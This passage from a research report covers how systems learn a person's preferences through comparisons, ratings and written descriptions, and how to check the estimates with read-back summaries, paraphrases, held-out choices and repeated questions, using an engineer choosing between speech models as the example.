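For each student, the 300 answers required about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of input and nearly as many of output. If a million tokens cost $1 to read and $5 to write, that comes to about 60 cents, less than the value of two minutes of a student's time at $20 an hour. Writing the description probably takes the student longer than that. The paper describes the method as requiring much less effort from students, but no students took part. A language model wrote the descriptions from the true values, so it remains unclear whether writing a detailed paragraph is less work than making 20 comparisons.

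### Choosing and combining formats during a session

A system can also choose the format of each question as it goes along. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, give each format *f* the score

ψ(*f*) / (*V*(*f*)·*C*(*f*)) + √(ln *t* / *n*(*f*)),

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here ψ is the chance that the person will answer in that format, *C* is the cost of an answer, *t* is the number of the current round, and *n* is how often the person has answered in that format. The paper calls *V* information gain, but a high *V* lowers the score. *V* measures how far the system's model still is from the feedback after learning from it, so the rule favours formats that leave a small gap.

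Suppose people respond 90 percent of the time when asked to approve or reject an action, and 60 percent of the time when asked to correct one. Approvals have a cost of 1 and a *V* of 0.5, and corrections have a cost of 3 and a *V* of 0.1. The first term is then 1.8 for approvals and 2.0 for corrections. In round 11, after eight approvals and two corrections, the second term adds 0.5 for approvals and 1.1 for corrections. Corrections have the higher total, so the system asks for one.

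In four simulated tasks, the rule did about as well as the alternatives or better. It requires the system to know in advance how likely people are to answer and how burdensome each format is for them, and it assumes that every answer is accurate. Free text wasn't one of the formats. In these experiments, the best order depended on the task. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better when a robot pushed a box, but asking for corrections first worked better when it had to avoid breaking vases. This doesn't contradict Bıyık and colleagues' theorem, because here the system chose the situations for the demonstrations.

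Once a system has answers in several formats, it can combine them in a single Gaussian process. In *POLAR*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) combine comparisons, ratings and suggested improvements by multiplying the probabilities of all the answers under each possible utility function. Each format has its own noise level, and they recommend the lowest for comparisons and the highest for ratings. Suggestions come in between because people can be wrong about options they haven't tried. For example, someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton may ask for a faster walk and then find it uncomfortable. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in different formats are independent.

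Combining more formats doesn't always improve the estimate. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. For each kind, they generated 10,000 items and trained a separate scoring model on them. They then used the models to train programs in ten simulated environments, such as walking robots and highway traffic.

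Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two based on descriptions generally did best. Descriptions were also more robust than ratings and comparisons to errors the researchers added. However, these "descriptions" were average true rewards for groups of similar situations, not words, and a person would find them very hard to state. The study also compared the formats using the same number of answers for each, rather than the same amount of a person's time.

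Metz and colleagues then averaged the scores from all six models. In one walking task, averaging worked as well as the best single kind of feedback. In another, it worked no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds works better than combining all six. They conclude that combining formats is promising but needs more research.

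### A 15-minute session for the engineer

Since there are four models and more training runs to come, the engineer would do best to divide their time among the formats. This plan allows 25 seconds per comparison, including reading time.

| Minutes | What the engineer does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Describes what the model is for and what would make it a failure | Reveals attributes the system doesn't know about |
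| 3–5 | Picks a favourite from A, B, C and D, then explains the choice | Gives the limit and the exchange rate |
| 5–6 | Rates the four models on an anchored scale | Shows whether even the best is good enough |
| 6–11 | Answers six comparisons twice, with the positions swapped | Tests the translation |
| 11–13 | Says what the questions have left out | Uses what the examples brought to mind |
| 13–15 | Chooses directly between the two leading models and answers any question left over | Settles the immediate decision |

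Suppose the engineer again says, "over 200 is unusable; below that, 20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy". The system can test this with made-up models. The third column shows what an engineer with the true utility function would choose.

| First option | Second option | Choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20 ms | 94%, 180 ms | First | A point of accuracy is worth less than 40 ms |
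| 95%, 120 ms | 87%, 40 ms | First | A point is worth more than 10 ms |
| 95%, 180 ms | 85%, 150 ms | First | There is no large penalty at 180 ms |
| 95%, 230 ms | 85%, 150 ms | Second | There is a penalty at 230 ms |
| 99%, 210 ms | 75%, 20 ms | First | The penalty is less than 14.5 points |
| 99%, 210 ms | 88%, 100 ms | Second | The penalty is more than 5.5 points |

The last four rows assume that the stated exchange rate is right, and the last two also assume that the limit is below 210 milliseconds. The options in each pair differ by at least 4 points of utility, so with a noise level of 2 the engineer would answer each question correctly at least 92 percent of the time. The chance of at least one mistake in six answers is still about 30 percent, so the plan asks each question twice. If the two answers disagree, the system can ask the question a third time in the last two minutes.

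These answers place D last, with a utility between 65.5 and 74.5 at the stated exchange rate. They don't settle whether A or B is better, because A would be better if a point of accuracy were worth more than 30 milliseconds. B is better according to the engineer's sentence, and the direct choice at the end tests that. The two are so close that the engineer will pick A about a third of the time, but deploying A instead of B would lower utility by only 1 point.

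## Checking the result against the person

A system should check its estimate of the engineer's utility function before acting on it. Some checks take none of the engineer's time, some take a minute, and others need dozens of answers or a second session weeks later. The checks that take the least time should come first, because a summary can reveal some mistakes without 50 test questions.

### Reading the preferences back

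The system might show the engineer this summary: "Utility is accuracy minus a twentieth of the delay. Reject any model over 200 milliseconds." The engineer would notice a wrong exchange rate, a lost condition such as "for overnight jobs", or a preference that the translator model added. The engineer probably wouldn't notice that "unusable" was an exaggeration, because the summary matches what they wrote. The system should therefore add a consequence that the engineer is much more likely to object to, such as "This means choosing a 75-percent model at 20 milliseconds over a 99-percent model at 210."

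Approval of the summary is weak evidence that it is right, as Wojtowicz and colleagues' results suggested. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of language-model replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice. People failed to report 91 percent of these 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The answer shown in its place wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

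People never saw the two replies side by side after choosing, and they had no personal stake in either. An engineer would probably be more alert to a false statement about their own work. But in earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed only a third to a half of the swaps in answers about their own moral and political attitudes. Some swaps also influenced later choices, so if the engineer approves a wrong summary, it may change the preference it was supposed to describe.

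A language model can't replace the person in this check. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, and nine almost always objected. When the experimenter openly pressed models to change a choice, the typical model did so 91 percent of the time.

### Rewording the text

The translator model can label the same pairs again from a paraphrase, such as "Anything slower than 200 milliseconds is out. Up to there, I'd give up a point of accuracy to save 20 milliseconds." Any label that changes because of the paraphrase depends on the wording rather than the meaning. Psychologists call consistency across paraphrases parallel-forms reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing it and running the original text several times, even with the model's random variation turned off.

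The repeated runs provide a baseline. If 2 of 64 labels change when the model reads the same text again, and 10 change when it reads the paraphrase, the wording probably accounts for about 8. But someone has to confirm that the paraphrase means the same thing as the original, since "Over 200 is bad", for example, would be a different preference.

The system can also check the translator model by asking it different questions about the same text. If the model puts B 1 point above A and 17 points above D, it should put A 16 points above D when asked to compare those two. The gaps should also be the same when the model rates each option on its own.

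Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this kind of test in dollars. They gave six language models a description of someone's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single option, and also how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the answers come from a single utility function, the difference between two maximum prices has to match the answer about the pair. The researchers found large disagreements, particularly between the two types of question, and averaging over repeated runs didn't remove them.

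They mention LILO and PEBOL as systems that rely on judgements of this kind, but did not test either. LILO's pairwise labels record which option is preferred, but not by how much, so the result is more worrying for systems that ask a language model for scores than it is for LILO.

Passing these tests shows only that the translation is stable. A translator that always takes "unusable" literally would interpret every paraphrase the same way, even if the person was exaggerating. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a language model predicted people's ratings of an experience from their written comments. Two runs gave exactly the same rating 87 percent of the time, but the predictions agreed with the ground truth only 67 percent of the time.

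### Deleting a sentence

If a sentence matters to the estimate, removing it should change the labels that depend on it and no others. The system has to choose the pairs carefully, because the labels for A, B, C and D would be the same with or without the 200-millisecond limit.

| Sentence removed | Pair | Label from the full text | Label after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 200 is unusable" | B, or 99% at 210 ms | B | Should switch, since the scores are now 87 and 88.5 |
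| "Over 200 is unusable" | B or A | B | Should stay the same |
| "20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy" | B or A | B | Could go either way |
| "For overnight jobs I would take D" | B or D, for phone calls | B | Should stay the same |

If the label in the top row doesn't switch, the translator model either didn't apply the limit or penalizes slow models for some other reason. If the label in the bottom row changes, the remark about overnight jobs has affected decisions about phone calls.

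The test is less clear when two sentences support the same label. An engineer who also wrote "callers hang up after a fifth of a second" has stated the limit twice, so deleting only one of the sentences might not change the label, and the system would have to remove both. The test also doesn't show whether the translator read a sentence correctly. If the translator treats a 10-point penalty as an absolute ban, removing the sentence still switches the label in the top row.

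### Predicting choices the system hasn't used

A held-out comparison is one that the engineer answers but the system does not use in the fit. The system predicts each held-out answer, then counts how many predictions were right. It must not use these answers to adjust the noise level or to choose between two translations, because they would then be part of the fit.

Suppose the system predicts 42 of 50 held-out choices, or 84 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 71 to 92 percent, so the system's true accuracy could be mediocre or excellent. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 200 comparisons, well over an hour of the engineer's time. With 8 right out of 10, the interval runs from 49 to 94 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

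The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. Sawtooth Software, which makes programs for conjoint analysis, advises against test questions with an obvious winner or equally attractive options. For the engineer, C against D has an obvious winner, because even the rule "faster is always better" predicts the answer. B and A are almost equally attractive, so with a noise level of 2 points, the engineer would give the same answer twice only 54 percent of the time.

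Random pairs also rarely reveal a specific misreading. If few of the models exceed the 200-millisecond limit, a system that has missed it will still predict most choices. It is better to use some random pairs to estimate overall accuracy, and to report separately on pairs where two plausible readings predict different answers.

The test can also check the system's confidence. If the system gave its 50 predictions an average probability of 96 percent, about 48 should be right. If those probabilities were accurate, 42 or fewer would be right in less than one in 1,000 such tests. A system that gets 42 right is therefore clearly overconfident, even though 84 percent accuracy sounds respectable.

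Marketing researchers have for decades tested the weights they infer from conjoint analysis against held-out choices. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, tested several versions of the method on consumer products. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) applied conjoint analysis to carbon capture policies, with 296 people. The ranges below cover the versions that each product study compared.

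| Choice | Options | Right by guessing | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-capture policies | 3, or none of them | 25% | 68% |
| Food processors | 6 | 17% | 26–50% |
| Fitness trackers | 9 | 11% | 36–45% |
| Food processors | 10 | 10% | 19–41% |
| Pizza menus | 16 | 6% | 22–49% |

A prediction rate means little unless you know how many options there were. Getting 49 percent right among 16 pizza menus is a better result than getting 60 percent right between two.

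In the pizza study, the accuracy of the predictions also depended heavily on the earlier questions. At the end, the 278 participants chose a menu they might actually receive. The method predicted 22 percent of these choices when the earlier questions were fixed but had real stakes, 33 percent when the questions adapted to earlier answers but were hypothetical, and 49 percent when they were adaptive and had real stakes. For the engineer, a test question has real stakes if the system will deploy the winner.

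Held-out comparisons can favour an estimate that comes from comparisons, as Bansal and colleagues found with their scoring models. If the engineer tends to decide close calls by the attribute that is easiest to read, a system trained on those comparisons also learns the habit, and it scores better for this when tested on more comparisons from the same screen. An estimate from the engineer's written reasons would score lower because it leaves the habit out. Asking for a few anchored ratings, or changing the display, would help separate the preference from the habit.

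### Repeating questions later

No system can predict answers perfectly if the person doesn't always give the same ones. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, provide a simple way to estimate this limit. Suppose each answer to a two-way choice has probability τ of being the wrong one for that person. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

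*r* = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

Solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2*r* − 1))/2.

If the engineer repeats 85 percent of their choices, the error rate τ is about 8 percent, and a perfect model of their preferences would match only about 92 percent of their answers. This assumes errors are independent and equally likely on every pair.

The limit on a model's accuracy is lower if the person's errors are concentrated on some pairs. An engineer who flips a coin on 30 percent of the questions and never errs on the rest would also repeat 85 percent of their answers if asked again, but no model could predict more than 85 percent of them.

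| Answers repeated | Best possible, errors equally likely on every pair | Best possible, some coin flips and no other errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 85% | 92% | 85% |
| 77% | 87% | 77% |
| 68% | 80% | 68% |

The system's 42 out of 50, or 84 percent, therefore looks better than it did, because with a limit of 85 percent it could hardly improve. But estimating the repeat rate also takes a large sample. If the engineer repeats 17 of 20 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 64 to 95 percent, which puts the limit between 76 and 97 percent even if errors are equally likely.

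Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint studies, on subjects such as housing and climate agreements, to measure how often people repeat a choice. People answered five questions and then the first one again, with the positions of the options swapped. On average, 77 percent made the same choice, ranging from 73 to 81 percent across the studies. In a separate survey, the rate after a week was 79.5 percent for choices of this kind and between 87 and 97 percent for three plain questions about the same political topics. Since the rate for these choices was no lower after a week than after a few minutes, most of the inconsistency seems to be momentary noise rather than changes of mind.

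They also found that the repeat rate hardly depended on what was in a pair, except in very artificial cases. This supports the assumption of equal errors, but it conflicts with the usual response models, in which people err more on close calls. People disagree about which calls are close, so averaging over many people may have hidden the pattern.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests the opposite. Ten people compared chatbot replies written with and without their personal information, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time overall, 74 percent if they had called it much better and 59 percent if they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the difference between those last two rates could be due to chance. Changing to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, so these rates aren't directly comparable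 with those for a choice between two options.

Ratings may be less stable than comparisons. *Comparisons Instead of Ratings* (Jones, Brun and Boyer, 2011) reports that comparisons were almost 20 percent more stable over time. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Their ratings on a personality questionnaire had a correlation of 0.95 between the two occasions. That figure can't be compared with a repeat rate, because a correlation can be high even if some ratings move by a point.

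Their study also shows how to use a repeat rate. On questions about social attitudes, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was correct 59.3 percent of the time. A language model given the text of a two-hour interview with each person was correct 69.4 percent of the time, halfway between the two. Given only a short self-description, it was correct 59.7 percent of the time, barely more than guessing the most common answer.

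The guide to Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio* recommends repeating at least one held-out question, so that researchers don't blame the model for the person's inconsistency. In *Keep it green, simple and socially fair* (2021), a study of how Dutch households want to trade electricity, the model predicted 70 percent of held-out choices, and 81 percent of people repeated their own choice when asked again. A perfect model can do at least as well as the repeat rate, so this one could have improved by at least 11 percentage points.

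An average score can hide room for improvement in predicting individual people. In *DRACULA* (2026), 18 people chose again which steps a research assistant program should take for some of their earlier requests. Their new choices predicted their old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, and GPT-5 predicted the old ones with a score of 0.664. GPT-5 seemed to have reached the limit on average, but it did poorly on some very consistent people and predicted some with unstable preferences well.

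A changed answer isn't always an error. One participant first wanted a report to begin by defining fall detection, which suited its audience, but later rejected this because they already knew what a fall was. In their appendix, Clayton and colleagues discuss models in which the utility itself varies from moment to moment. They concede that their correction would be inappropriate if this variation were the only cause of the inconsistency.

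Studies in which people write out their preferences from scratch twice seem to be very rare. The nearest evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (2026), which showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI model should behave. Of these, 92 percent agreed that the text still represented their preferences. But approving an existing text is much easier than writing the same thing again.

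A proper test would compare the labels from the original description with those from a new one, which the engineer writes a few weeks later without seeing the original. Suppose the labels agree 96 percent of the time when the translator model reads the same text twice, 91 percent for a paraphrase and 80 percent for the new description. The drop from 91 to 80 would be a rough estimate of how much the engineer's account had changed. Some of the drop might come from what the engineer happened to remember that day rather than from a change in preference.

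### Whether the preferred option helps

All these checks test whether the system knows what the engineer prefers, but the preferred option may still not serve the engineer's purpose. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap using Planorama, a website where 126 people used step-by-step plans to answer 300 mathematics and trivia questions.

Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for mathematics and a search engine for trivia. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. A statistical model combined accuracy and speed into a measure of how helpful each plan was, allowing for differences in skill.

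The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0 percent of the mathematics questions and 55.7 percent of the trivia questions. Guessing would get 50 percent. GPT-4o preferred the more helpful plan slightly more often, for 58.7 percent of the mathematics questions and 56.3 percent of the trivia questions.

Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the measured results must sometimes have favoured the less helpful of two plans, and such errors pull the agreement towards 50 percent. Another result avoids this difficulty. Participants were generally about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had picked as with the one they had rejected, so their choices didn't reflect private knowledge of what worked for them.

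People tended to prefer shorter plans, although being shorter didn't make the mathematics plans more helpful. Other flaws appeared only when people followed the plans. For a trivia question about a film director's notable works, people preferred the plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit", but this search led several of them to an irrelevant page.

The questions had right answers. People were predicting what would help them, and a prediction can be wrong in a way that a preference for jazz can't. The engineer's choice involves both prediction and taste. How much accuracy to give up for speed is partly a matter of judgement, but whether callers notice a 120-millisecond delay is a question of fact. Asking the engineer more questions couldn't settle it, but a day's trial of A and B on real calls could.

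### When the checks disagree

Suppose the engineer approves the summary "reject any model over 200 milliseconds", then picks the 99-percent model at 210 milliseconds over the 75-percent model at 20 milliseconds in a held-out comparison. The choice may have been a slip or the rule an exaggeration, so the system should ask again. It is safer to show the two models afresh, with their positions swapped, and to mention the rule only after the engineer has answered, than to ask "You chose the slower model. Why?", because Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made.

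A disagreement between two readings of the engineer's preferences is urgent only when they favour different options. If the limit is really a 10-point penalty, a model over 200 milliseconds can't score above 80 even with perfect accuracy, so it loses to B, which scores 87. B also wins if the limit is absolute. As long as B is available, the system can keep both readings and ask the engineer about something else.

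When a statement has more than one plausible reading, it is better to check which option wins under each reading, and ask the engineer if the winners differ, than to average the readings. Averaging can let an unlikely literal reading decide the result. If the system represents an absolute limit as a penalty of 1,000 points, even a 5 percent chance that the engineer meant the limit literally adds 50 points to the expected penalty, which may outweigh every other difference between the options.

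For a single important decision, such as which model to deploy, the engineer can look at the trial results and choose between the finalists. The estimated utility function is then needed only to produce the short list. The engineer can't make every choice for a system that makes thousands of small decisions a day, but the system can send the engineer the few cases on which the readings disagree and treat each of the engineer's decisions as new evidence.

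If the engineer's answer to the same question keeps changing, asking again is unlikely to help. If the options are nearly equal, either is fine. Otherwise, the answer probably depends on something the system hasn't recorded, such as who will read the report on fall detection, and it would be more useful to ask about that.
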